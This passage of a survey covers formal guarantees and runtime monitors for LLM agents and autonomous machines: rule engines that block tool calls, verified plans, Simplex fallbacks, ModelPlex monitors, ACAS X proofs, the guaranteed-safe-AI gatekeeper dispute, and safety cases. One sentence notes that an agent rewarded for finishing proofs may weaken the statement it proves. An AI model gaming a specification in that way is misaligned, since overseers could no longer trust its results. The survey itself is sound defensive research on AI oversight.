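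### Checking each action

A rule engine can check each tool call just before it runs, even if nobody knows what the agent will do next. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that their system, Agent-C, keeps every run compliant. Their central argument is by induction. An empty record of actions breaks no rules, and the engine allows a call only if the record would still comply with that call added, so the record always complies.

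Agent-C's engine has to decide on a call before it knows what the tool will return, so its rules can refer to the results of earlier calls but not to the result of the current one. Adding that result to the record afterwards can't turn a compliant record into a violation. As with a shield, the proof holds for any language model, however badly it behaves.

Agent-C uses a logic solver to make the language model produce compliant calls as it writes, instead of simply rejecting bad ones. Dantas and colleagues report that this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's task completion score also rose slightly, from 66.1% to 70.6%.

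Nguyen's *VerAct* likewise has a language model propose actions and a symbolic program verify them. Over 28,080 episodes with four language models, the agents succeeded 80.1% of the time and never violated an encoded constraint. This design should prevent such violations if the program works, so the comparisons are more informative. Guardrails based on code generation achieved only 15.4%, and having language models verify their own actions reduced performance by 41%, mainly because of arithmetic errors and confusion about time.

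This seems to contradict the plan-checking study, in which GPT-5 did better without a formal tool. GPT-5 probably did worse with the tool because it had to write a new formal model for every plan, and some of those models contained errors, whereas VerAct's constraints were already encoded.

Rules about what must eventually happen are harder to enforce. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, give the example that every search must be followed by a citation, □(search → ◇cite). An unfinished run can't violate this rule, because the citation may still come, so a rule engine has no particular call to block. AgentLTL checks such rules after the run has ended. It then gives the whole run a compliance score:

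C = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all the rules)

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven language models on 12 kinds of procedure at five levels of difficulty, with 360 runs per model in each of three settings. In the first, the agent ran freely. In the second, the engine blocked a bad call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it. In the third, the run ended after the agent repeatedly violated the same rule.

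Warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models, with the largest gains for the weakest, while two strong models did slightly worse. Ending runs early was the worst setting for four of the seven, because the agents had no chance to recover. Warnings can't guarantee compliance, because a call goes through if the agent repeats it, so these results mainly show how agents respond to correction.

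The same score can serve as a reward in training. Elkoussy and Perez combined it with rewards for correct answers and for closeness to a reference run to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. On kinds of procedure it had not trained on, the model's accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5. Such training makes violations rarer but does not prove that the model will comply.

### Treating the language model as a policy

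The fourth design checks the language model's own choices. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) starts from a given Markov decision process and a requirement in PCTL, a logic for statements such as "the probability of running out of fuel is below 0.1". The tool describes the first state in words, prompts the language model for an action, and adds every state that action may lead to. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. Every reachable state then has one action chosen by the language model, so the model checker Storm can compute the exact probability of failure.

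The checks covered five small open models in three toy environments. In the first, a taxi must reach a petrol station before its fuel runs out. In the second, an agent crosses a slippery frozen lake with holes. In the third, a trader tries to increase its capital without going bankrupt. The last row of the table gives the results for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into the water | Trader goes bankrupt |
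|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | No result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's perfect score on the lake is misleading, because its policy never falls in but also never reaches the goal. The lake is a four-by-four grid with the goal six moves from the start, so any route to the goal passes through at least seven squares. Mistral's policy can reach only four.

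These results are exact, which testing could not achieve, but the method's conditions rule out most real agents. Someone must supply the Markov decision process. The language model must always give the same answer to the same prompt, which Gross and colleagues ensure by fixing its random seed. It must also choose from the current state alone, whereas most agents use the whole conversation. For those agents, each possible conversation would count as a separate state. Even without memory, computation is slow, and with DeepSeek-R1 it took more than four hours on the lake, where the model could reach only 17 states.

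### Does blocking actions prevent tasks from being finished?

Rule engines are the most practical of the four designs, but they don't guarantee that the agent will finish its task. In one example from the review by Dantas and colleagues, a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues treat this as evidence that enforcement reduces safe completion, an effect known as the verifier tax.

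The figures come from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on tasks from τ-bench. This benchmark simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. The checker was the same language model with a different prompt, not a formal tool, and if it rejected three proposals in a row, the last one went through anyway. The 94% is the highest rate the study found, for GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks.

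The study also ran the agents without a checker:

| Model and tasks | Completed, no checker | Completed safely, no checker | Completed, with checker | Completed safely, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

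Safe completion was as low or lower without the checker, so blocking can't be the cause. These models failed most of the tasks in any case and usually broke a rule when they succeeded. Rejections also seem to have done little harm. Among the agents with checkers, episodes with a rejection and no other error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for episodes with neither. The clearest drawback was that the versions with a planner and a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

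Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding "Very Low", their lowest rating, which means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. They give the same rating to seven of the field's nine main claims, including the translation percentages and the claim that rule engines achieve full compliance in closed settings. The other two are rated "Moderate". Most of the claims rest on one or two studies in narrow domains.

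Newer models do much better on similar tasks. He and colleagues tested four of them on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, comparing agents with no guard, with a rule engine called AgentSpec, and with their own system, Soteria. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed without a violation.

| Model | Airline: no guard | Airline: AgentSpec | Airline: Soteria | Retail: no guard | Retail: AgentSpec | Retail: Soteria |
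|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 20.2 | 19.3 | 35.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.0 | 36.0 | 62.0 | 34.2 | 32.5 | 45.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 26.0 | 70.0 | 31.6 | 29.8 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 37.7 | 90.4 |

AgentSpec helped three of the four models on the airline tasks, but all four did worse with it on the retail tasks, some only slightly. Blocking calls can therefore reduce safe completion. Soteria also blocks calls, but every model completed more tasks safely with it in both domains. The main difference is that Soteria's agents have a verified plan to return to after a call is refused.

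### Why safe steps are not enough

Suppose an airline's agent has to cancel a booking and refund the fare. It must read the fare from the booking before it pays a refund, but cancelling deletes the booking. Cancelling first breaks no rule, so a rule engine that tests only the current call will allow it. The agent can then never read the fare, so the engine will correctly block every refund. The passenger loses the flight and gets no refund, even though each executed step was safe.

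Searching backwards for the winning region exposes the mistake before it happens. If the tools always work, the search goes like this:

| Round | State that joins the winning region | Action that leads towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Refund paid | None needed |
| 1 | Booking cancelled, fare known | Pay the refund |
| 2 | Booking exists, fare known | Cancel |
| 3 | Booking exists, fare unknown | Read the fare |

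The state "booking cancelled, fare unknown" is never added to this region, so a shield built from the region would block cancellation until the agent had read the fare.

An agent that keeps reading the fare stays in the region but never finishes, like the robot that waits at the depot forever. To finish, it must also keep moving to states from earlier rounds.

MENTOR applies both ideas to tool calls. In its main example, an agent books business trips under a manual that requires it to check the distance before booking and forbids flights under 500 km. The system turns the manual into a game between the agent and its tools. In each state, it blocks unsafe calls, which break a rule at once or make a later violation unavoidable, and recommends progressing calls, which bring the agent closer to meeting its outstanding obligations. If the agent tries to book too early, it receives the rule it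 would have broken and a suggestion to check the distance first. The agent also can't declare the task finished until it has booked the trip or reached a limit on the number of calls.

Temporal formulas cover the order of calls but not details such as the class of a ticket. MENTOR uses a logic solver to check these details and can suggest corrected values when it blocks a call.

Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and counted a task as a success only if all five runs succeeded. On airline tasks adapted from τ²-bench, MENTOR raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 34% to 61% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 55% to 64%. On retail tasks, GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 21% to 40% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 23% to 26%. The last gain is well within the margin of error, and with about 50 tasks in each domain, only the larger differences are convincing.

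This does not guarantee that the agent will finish. Anand and colleagues call a step safe if some compliant way to finish still exists after it, even if the agent can't force that outcome. The agent may also ignore the advice. A second language model turns the request and some tool results into formal facts, and if it misreads a distance, MENTOR applies the wrong rule.

Soteria has the language model write a plan with branches, which the program verifier Dafny checks before the agent calls any tool. Let Σ(s) be everything the verifier can establish about the plan's data at step s, let g be the condition on a branch, and let Pₐ be what tool a requires of its inputs. The first two checks are:

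Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ Pₐ

Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ

The upper formula ensures that every call has valid inputs, and the lower one that some branch is always open. For example, a plan with one branch for bookings made up to 24 hours ago and another for bookings more than 30 hours old would fail because neither branch covers a booking made 26 hours ago. Dafny also checks that every path through the plan obeys the policy. In He and colleagues' example, the verifier rejects a plan that cancels a recent booking without checking whether the passenger has already flown.

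A verified plan resembles a winning strategy, except that it may also end by properly refusing the request, and it relies on the tools behaving as described. The agent doesn't have to follow the plan. A monitor checks every tool call and blocks any that break the rules, and the agent can then consult the plan's remaining steps. If the planner can't produce a fully verified plan in its allotted attempts, the agent uses the best partial plan, and the monitor still enforces the rules.

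A library of verified parts for standard procedures makes such plans easier to write. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini produced verified plans at 65 of 68 planning turns with the library and 38 of 60 without it.

Soteria's agents committed no violations on the 207 tasks with any of the four models. This was to be expected, because He and colleagues measured the same kind of rules they enforced, and the gains in completed tasks are the stronger result. Those gains are large, but it isn't clear how much of them comes from the plan, because the researchers didn't test the monitor without one. Adding the monitor to agents that already had verified plans raised safe completion on the airline tasks from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini 3 Flash.

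On 43 longer tasks involving files and documents, Soteria raised Claude Opus 4.6's safe completion rate from 11.6% to 18.6%. Without a guard, Opus finished 30.2% of these tasks if violations are ignored, so compliance still lowered the completion rate. Soteria made a new plan at every turn of a conversation, which raised the average computing cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80. The longer tasks needed only one plan each, and their average cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

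Both systems check only tool calls, so an agent can give a passenger false information about refunds without breaking any rule they enforce.

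## How far do the guarantees reach into the real world?

Every guarantee described so far is a theorem about a model, and only inspection and observation can show whether the model matches the world. The main objection to assured autonomy is that a proof therefore depends on the same kind of evidence as the testing it was meant to improve on. If that evidence is weak, even a rigorous proof supports only a weak conclusion about the real world. A proof can even do harm if it persuades people to test less.

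According to Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, the greatest barrier to certifying a system is ensuring that its formal model agrees with the assumptions engineers made at earlier stages. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) adds that a robot's changing surroundings make it hard to capture every interaction. Of the 181 papers it surveyed, 130 used model checking and only 24 used runtime verification, in which a monitor watches the machine while it operates.

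### Four ways for a correct proof to fail

The model may leave out something that can happen. In July 2002 a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. The collision-avoidance system TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they obeyed him. The planes collided, and all 71 people on board died. A model in which pilots always follow TCAS leaves out this sequence of events, so even a correct proof of safety in that model would not cover the accident.

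A specification may look right and still omit what people wanted. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from a program that translates mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The program was given a deliberately false statement, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). It declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the "if" part is never true and the false statement becomes provable. People also miss errors in specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited CLEVER, a benchmark for writing programs together with proofs of their correctness. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted.

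The agent may perceive the world wrongly. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unidentified object, but never as a pedestrian. A proof that the car brakes for everything it classifies as a pedestrian would not have protected her.

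Finally, the code that runs may differ from what the proof describes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports on a verified version of the compression library zlib. Its author tested the program on many generated inputs and found a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for it. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run, which the proof didn't cover. A model of existing code can also be inaccurate. Tolmach and Klaus describe a model of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The model kept old votes in memory after new ones arrived, but the real program overwrites them.

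### What researchers proved about ACAS X

ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, is one of the few real products that researchers have systematically compared with a proof. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it to give pilots vertical advice such as "do not climb". The advice comes mainly from a huge table of numbers that its designers computed from a Markov decision process, and the table contains no reasoning on which to base a proof.

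In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) independently worked out where each piece of advice to a pilot is safe. They used a hybrid model, which combines discrete decisions with continuous motion, and proved their results in a theorem prover. The other aircraft must stay out of a zone shaped like a hockey puck around the pilot's own aircraft, extending 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet up and down. Entering this zone counts as a near mid-air collision.

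Let r(t) be the horizontal distance between the aircraft at time t and h(t) the vertical distance. In simplified form, an advisory is safe if every flight path that complies with it satisfies:

L: for every t ≥ 0, r(t) > 500 or h(t) > 100

The result depends on how quickly the pilot responds. For a "do not climb" advisory, Jeannin and colleagues assume that the pilot reacts after five seconds and then changes the vertical speed at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, about 8 feet per second every second. If the aircraft is climbing at 25 feet per second and an intruder is flying level 300 feet above it, the aircraft rises 125 feet before the pilot reacts and another 39 feet before it levels off. The remaining 136 feet of vertical separation are enough, however close the two aircraft come horizontally. If the intruder had started 250 feet above, the gap would have shrunk to 86 feet, and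 the advisory would be safe only if the aircraft stayed far enough apart horizontally.

*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates the central theorem in this form, with L written slightly differently:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

The square brackets mean "after every possible run of". In each round, the system either issues a new advisory that passes the test L or keeps the old one (skip). The pilot then chooses an acceleration within the advisory's limits, and the aircraft move. The star means that this can repeat any number of times. If the first advisory is safe and a few simple initial conditions hold, no run ends in a collision.

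Checking L directly would mean considering every future moment, so Jeannin and colleagues also derived an explicit version that a computer can evaluate using only the current positions and speeds. This let them test enormous numbers of entries in the table.

### Where the proof and the product disagreed

The comparison, which used development versions of ACAS X, revealed states in which the system's advice fell outside the proved safe regions. In one of these states, the system issued a "do not climb" advisory on a course that led to a collision unless a later advisory corrected it.

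Such a conflict isn't necessarily a fault, because ACAS X updates its advice as an encounter develops. An advisory that would be dangerous if the pilot followed it forever may be harmless for a few seconds. There may also be no safe advisory left. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved results for a weaker condition: an advisory must be safe for now, and some later advisory must still be able to prevent a collision. The states that meet this condition resemble a winning region, and a conflict with this weaker condition is much stronger evidence of a problem.

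The theorem covers only the pilots and intruders in the model. In the example with 300 feet of separation, a pilot who takes seven seconds to react instead of five ends up 86 feet below the intruder, within the forbidden vertical distance. If the pilot reacts on time but the intruder then starts to descend at 500 feet per minute, the gap falls below 100 feet in less than five seconds.

Dealing with these cases means putting more of them into the model. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) removes the severe restrictions earlier analyses placed on the intruder's manoeuvres. It treats the intruder as an opponent in a game and proves under which conditions the pilot can always manoeuvre to avoid a collision. In *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues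 allowed for accelerations that vary unpredictably and used their verified conditions to independently evaluate the final version of ACAS X.

The proofs gave engineers a valuable and precise way to find suspicious advice, but did not establish that the product is safe. Even this fairly favourable case, with two aircraft, a handful of quantities and well-understood physics, needed several rounds of modelling.

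### Keeping a simple controller in reserve

Engineers don't have to verify everything an agent might do. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), a complicated controller normally runs the machine while a simple, verified one stands by. A decision module switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves the region where that controller can keep it safe. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller uses simpler laws based on the older 747's.

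For a hospital robot the simple controller could just brake. Let v be the robot's speed, A the greatest acceleration the complicated controller can command, b the braking rate, and T the time between checks. The robot may leave the complicated controller in charge for another T seconds only if the distance d to the nearest obstacle satisfies:

d > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance the robot covers before the next check if it accelerates as hard as it can, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. At 1 metre per second, with A = 0.5, b = 1 and T = 0.2, the total is about 0.82 metres. As with a shield, the argument holds whatever the complicated controller does.

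Shields and Simplex both need a safe action to fall back on. A hospital robot can usually stop where it is, but stopping in a doorway during a fire is unsafe, and an aircraft has to keep flying. The simple controller's safety also depends on an accurate model of the world. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 0.7 metres per second squared, it needs 1.07 metres to be safe, so switching to the simple controller at 0.82 metres is too late.

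### Testing the model while the machine runs

ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, is a method for detecting errors like the one about the floor. It generates monitors from a verified model, along with proofs that the monitors check the right thing. Suppose the sensors measure a state x at one moment and a state x⁺ at the next. The monitor checks whether the model has any run that goes from x to x⁺. A theorem prover turns this check into ordinary arithmetic in advance, so the machine can do it quickly during operation.

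ModelPlex uses this idea for three kinds of check:

- A controller monitor tests whether the model permits a command, before the machine carries it out.
- A model monitor tests whether the measured motion is one that the model allows.
- A prediction monitor tests whether disturbances up to a stated size could make the machine unsafe before the next check.

If a check fails, the machine switches to a fallback action, as in Simplex. The original theorem applies as long as the checks succeed, so engineers no longer have to assume that the model is always right. They still have to assume that the sensors are accurate enough.

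On the wet floor, the model monitor can detect the problem too late to prevent a collision. Suppose the robot was barely far enough from an obstacle at the last check and then accelerated to 1.1 metres per second. It starts to brake 0.605 metres from the obstacle, exactly the distance it would need to stop on a dry floor. After 0.2 seconds of braking, the model predicts a speed of 0.90 metres per second, but the robot is still moving at 0.96. The monitor correctly detects that the floor isn't behaving as the proof assumed. By then the robot has 0.40 metres left and needs 0.66 to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 0.6 metres per second.

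A monitor can prevent harm only if it notices the violation while a safe action remains. The robot might have tested its brakes gently at the start of the corridor, when it had plenty of room. Designers can also widen the margins, but this makes the robot slower. Some violations give no useful warning. If the scanner misses a person completely, the measurements may fit the model until the collision.

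Neither Simplex nor ModelPlex protects against a bad specification. A monitor generated from a model and a requirement can't detect when the requirement fails to capture what the hospital intended.

### The dispute over guarantees for general AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed extending this approach to the most capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect everything around it, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The proof could establish that the probability of harm stays below a limit, rather than that harm is impossible, and the world model could include uncertainty about its own accuracy.

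ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, launched a £59 million programme along these lines called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its director. The original plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would help experts model a particular domain, such as an electricity grid, and check what other AI systems proposed to do there. The gatekeeper would let an action through only if it came with a verified guarantee.

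Andrew Dickson rejects the stronger hopes for this approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay from the same year. He accepts that formal methods work for well-defined software, but argues that the threats people fear most from AI involve biology, human behaviour and other parts of the physical world that nobody can model in enough detail. Even with a perfect model, somebody would still have to measure the starting conditions. Anyone can download and check a mathematical proof, but checking a guarantee about a physical device also requires inspecting the device, and inspecting it again if someone may have tampered with it.

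For a machine that makes DNA to order, researchers could realistically prove that the software rejects every sequence on a list of known pathogens. But to prove that the machine never makes anything dangerous, they would need to know what any given sequence could do in a human body. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, by a maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis, draws a related distinction between the properties people want and the specifications that might ensure them.

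Dalrymple and colleagues have a reasonable answer to part of this. A world model can be conservative and include every outcome that might happen, so it doesn't have to predict which one will. In the analyses of ACAS X, for example, the intruder aircraft could move freely, so there was no need to predict what its pilot would do.

But a conservative model can restrict the agent too much, because adding possible outcomes to an action can only shrink the winning region. Adding enough of them leaves the agent no safe action. The dispute is therefore about whether a model can be broad enough to contain the dangerous outcomes and still leave the agent something useful to do. This seems achievable for an electricity grid, since engineers know the physics and already operate within calculated limits. For an assistant that sends messages to people, the outcomes include whatever those people do next.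 No one has a trustworthy and informative model of that, so Dickson seems to be right about the broadest version of the proposal. His argument is much weaker against guarantees for a bounded domain, or for the software that confines an AI system to one.

### Proofs have become much cheaper

For decades, cost was the main practical reason not to prove software correct. The best-known verified operating-system kernel, seL4, has about 8,700 lines of C code and took experts years to verify. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, December 2025) forecast that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, May 2026) still described verified code as too expensive for most production use.

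In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Anthropic's researchers worked with Theorem, a formal-methods company, and started from fuzz tests, small programs that run a library on generated inputs to find crashes. They turned what each test checked into a property that had to hold for every input. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked them.

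EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the theorems guarantee each program finishes normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Testing can cover only a tiny fraction of these inputs, since even a ten-byte input has more than 10²⁴ possible values. The work took a few weeks and uncovered bugs that had escaped detection for years. Claude patched bugs found along the way.

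Readers don't have to trust Claude to believe these proofs, just as they don't have to trust a planner whose plans pass a verified validator. They still have to trust the statement of each theorem, Rocq's kernel, and the model of the computer. The model describes a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most phones and laptops use other processors, so they run different compiled code that these theorems don't cover. The property is also modest, since a compression library that never crashes but returns the wrong file would satisfy it.

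Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, welcomes the method because proofs about compiled code remove the need to trust the compiler. He points out that the models of the processor and of Linux still need to be checked separately, and he would prefer that people name the verified properties instead of speaking of "formally verified software".

### Which failures cheaper proofs can address

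Proofs that take less work help most where code differs from the model used to verify it. Programmers can now verify the compiled program instead of a simplified description of it, and repeat the proof after each change. For an agent, this could cover the synthesis tool, the monitor, the decision module and the software that connects them. The bug in Lean's runtime was one such difference between code and model, and extending the proof to the runtime would have caught it. The benefit already extends to software that controls physical machines. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports on a largely automatic system that proved more than 1,200 theorems about three existing programs and found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

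Outcomes missing from a model are a harder case. When proofs are easy to produce, researchers can replace convenient assumptions with weaker ones and check which guarantees still hold. Moving from an intruder with a fixed course to one modeled as a player in a game might take weeks instead of years. A prover can also show exactly which assumption a guarantee needs, so engineers can measure that one carefully. But a proof can't reveal that a crew may obey a controller instead of the collision-avoidance system. People learn this from accidents, experiments and experience, and AI-written proofs don't make that learning any easier.

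Automated proving could make specifications better or worse. A failed proof often exposes a mistake in the requirement, and Sosso and colleagues used AI agents to find the errors in CLEVER. Designers could also have a machine try to prove dozens of consequences of a specification, then look for absurd ones. But Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it is proving. They think the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications and models. If people review specifications and models no faster than before, faster proving will mostly produce more theorems that nobody has read.

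Formal guarantees help least with errors in perception. A prover can show that a small change to an image doesn't alter a neural network's answer, or that a car slows down whenever its classification is uncertain. It can't prove that the network recognises pedestrians, because no formula defines what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, or what a pipe looks like on sonar.

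## What must a safety case show before an agent may act without a human?

No proof can establish that a hospital robot's camera recognises people, but the hospital still has to decide whether the robot may work alone. Engineers set out the grounds for such a decision in a safety case, which is another name for an assurance case. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), it argues that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. It has four parts:

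- A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the robot stops before it touches anyone".
- The context fixes where the claim applies, for example on dry floors in one wing during the day.
- The argument explains why several smaller claims together establish a larger one.
- The evidence supports the smallest claims. It may be a proof, a test result, a record of past use or an expert's opinion.

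A proof usually serves as evidence, but it can also supply part of the argument, because it shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Each assumption then becomes a claim that needs its own evidence. *ACCESS* (2024) builds such a case for an underwater vehicle, with formal verification of the safety controller as one item of evidence among many.

### When nobody is ready to step in

The car industry's scale of automation makes the difference clear. As IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains, a level 2 system needs a driver who watches the road all the time, and a level 3 system needs one who can take over when asked. A level 4 system drives with no supervision at all, but only under certain conditions. (IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is an American research body.)

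A supervising driver does many things that never appear in a specification, such as smelling smoke or noticing a flooded road ahead. In the *Assured Autonomy Survey*, Rouff and Watkins (2022) point out that an autonomous system has to cope with failed hardware and faulty sensor data by itself, since there may be nobody to detect the problem. Errors also become riskier, because there may be nobody to stop the machine from doing harm.

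Removing the human supervisor adds two claims to the safety case. The agent must recognise when it is leaving the setting its developers approved it for, and it must then reach a safe state without help. A car might park at the roadside, for example, and a hospital robot might stop in an alcove where it doesn't block a bed.

### A safety case for the hospital robot

Suppose the robot carries samples between the depot and the ward during the day, on dry floors, at no more than 1 metre per second. The hospital will accept a collision with a person on at most one trip in 100,000. A small safety case could look like this, with the main kind of support for each of the smallest claims in brackets:

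- With nobody supervising it, the robot hits a person on at most one trip in 100,000.
  - Within its permitted setting, it stops before it reaches anyone.
    - If a sensor reports a person in time, and the brakes and the person behave as modelled, the robot stops in time. (Proof)
    - The laser scanner and the camera together miss at most one person in a million. (Tests)
    - The brakes and the floor perform as modelled. (Tests)
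  - If it leaves that setting, it notices and reaches a safe state alone.
    - From every state that its strategy allows, it can reach a stopping place. (Proof)
    - Its monitors detect a wet floor, a fire alarm or a failed sensor early enough. (Tests)
    - The stopping places are safe, even during an evacuation. (Judgement)
  - The program on the robot carries out the verified strategy. (Proof)
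  - The list of hazards is complete, and the limit of one trip in 100,000 is acceptable. (Judgement)

Establishing the top claim by testing alone would take the hospital more than eight years at 100 trips a day. It would need about 300,000 trips without a collision to be 95% confident that the collision rate is below one in 100,000 trips. Any change to the robot would also put the earlier results in doubt.

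The tree can shorten this considerably. Suppose the robot passes ten people on each trip. If everything else works perfectly, its sensors can miss at most one person in a million. If the scanner and the camera fail independently, each can miss one person in 1,000, and about 3,000 staged encounters without a miss would be enough to support that rate for each sensor. The proof makes these tests worthwhile, because detecting a person would not help if the robot could still fail to stop.

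The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is with a patient lying on the floor under a dark blanket, and both sensors always miss such a patient. The combined miss rate is then about 100 times the limit. Even so, a random sample of 3,000 encounters would contain no such patient about three times in four, and each sensor could pass its test. Somebody has to think of such cases, because random testing will probably miss them.

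The claims about leaving the permitted setting matter just as much. If the floor is wet on one trip in 1,000 and the monitor misses one wet floor in 100, the robot moves outside the conditions of its proof on one trip in 100,000 without the monitor detecting it. If each of those trips ended in a collision, the collisions would use up the hospital's whole allowance.

The people who build a safety case usually want it to succeed, which can affect what they look for. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among the main criticisms of the method, along with too little guidance on constructing good arguments and difficulty expressing uncertainty. Labelling the claims that rest on judgement helps a little, because an outside reviewer then knows where to start.

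### Keeping the case up to date: DARPA's programme

Engineers write a safety case before the machine starts work, but the facts it relies on can change. DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy programme in August 2017 to address this problem in machines that learn. The goal, which DARPA called continual assurance, was for engineers to establish safety provisionally at design time, then monitor and re-evaluate it as the machine and its surroundings changed.

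According to the programme's 2017 briefing, existing model-based safety cases worked only for machines that didn't learn and operated in well-understood surroundings. Testing was no substitute because testing self-driving cars would take 11 billion miles, or 500 years of driving, and cost $6 billion, according to a RAND estimate the briefing cites.

The programme's main idea was conditional evidence, which counts only while certain conditions hold. In the hospital, tests might show that the camera detects people in normal light. A monitor checks the light level while the robot runs. If the lights fail, the test results no longer support the claim about the sensors, so the robot slows down or stops. DARPA wanted software to re-evaluate the whole safety case in this way during operation, which it called dynamic assurance. Formal verification would supply some of the conditional evidence, with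 monitors checking the assumptions of each proof, much as ModelPlex does.

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the demonstrations that ended the 18-month first phase. On a small Boeing test aircraft, the software detected an obstacle during taxiing and steered around it. When the camera feed became noisy or obscured, the software stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely. Collins Aerospace, which worked on the aircraft with several partners, also simulated a defect in a learned component and showed a run-time monitor intervening.

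Teams from Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that inspected structures on the seafloor without a map of the area. It needed much less time and energy than before, and did in one mission what typically takes several. These efficiency gains don't show that the vehicle became safer. A third demonstration used a military ground vehicle with a verified method for telling the ground from obstacles in laser-scanner data.

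DARPA's account of the demonstrations gives no failure rates, false-alarm rates or numbers of trials, so the demonstrations show that the monitors can work but not how often they do. The account also gives no measurements to compare with the 2017 briefing's illustrative targets, which were for monitoring to take 50% of the system's normal computing resources in the first phase and 10% in the last, and for physical trials to fall to a thousandth of the usual 10,000 to 100,000. Sandeep Neema, who managed the programme, said at the time that important work remained before anyone could use the technology in the real world.

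### How the main frameworks treat proofs

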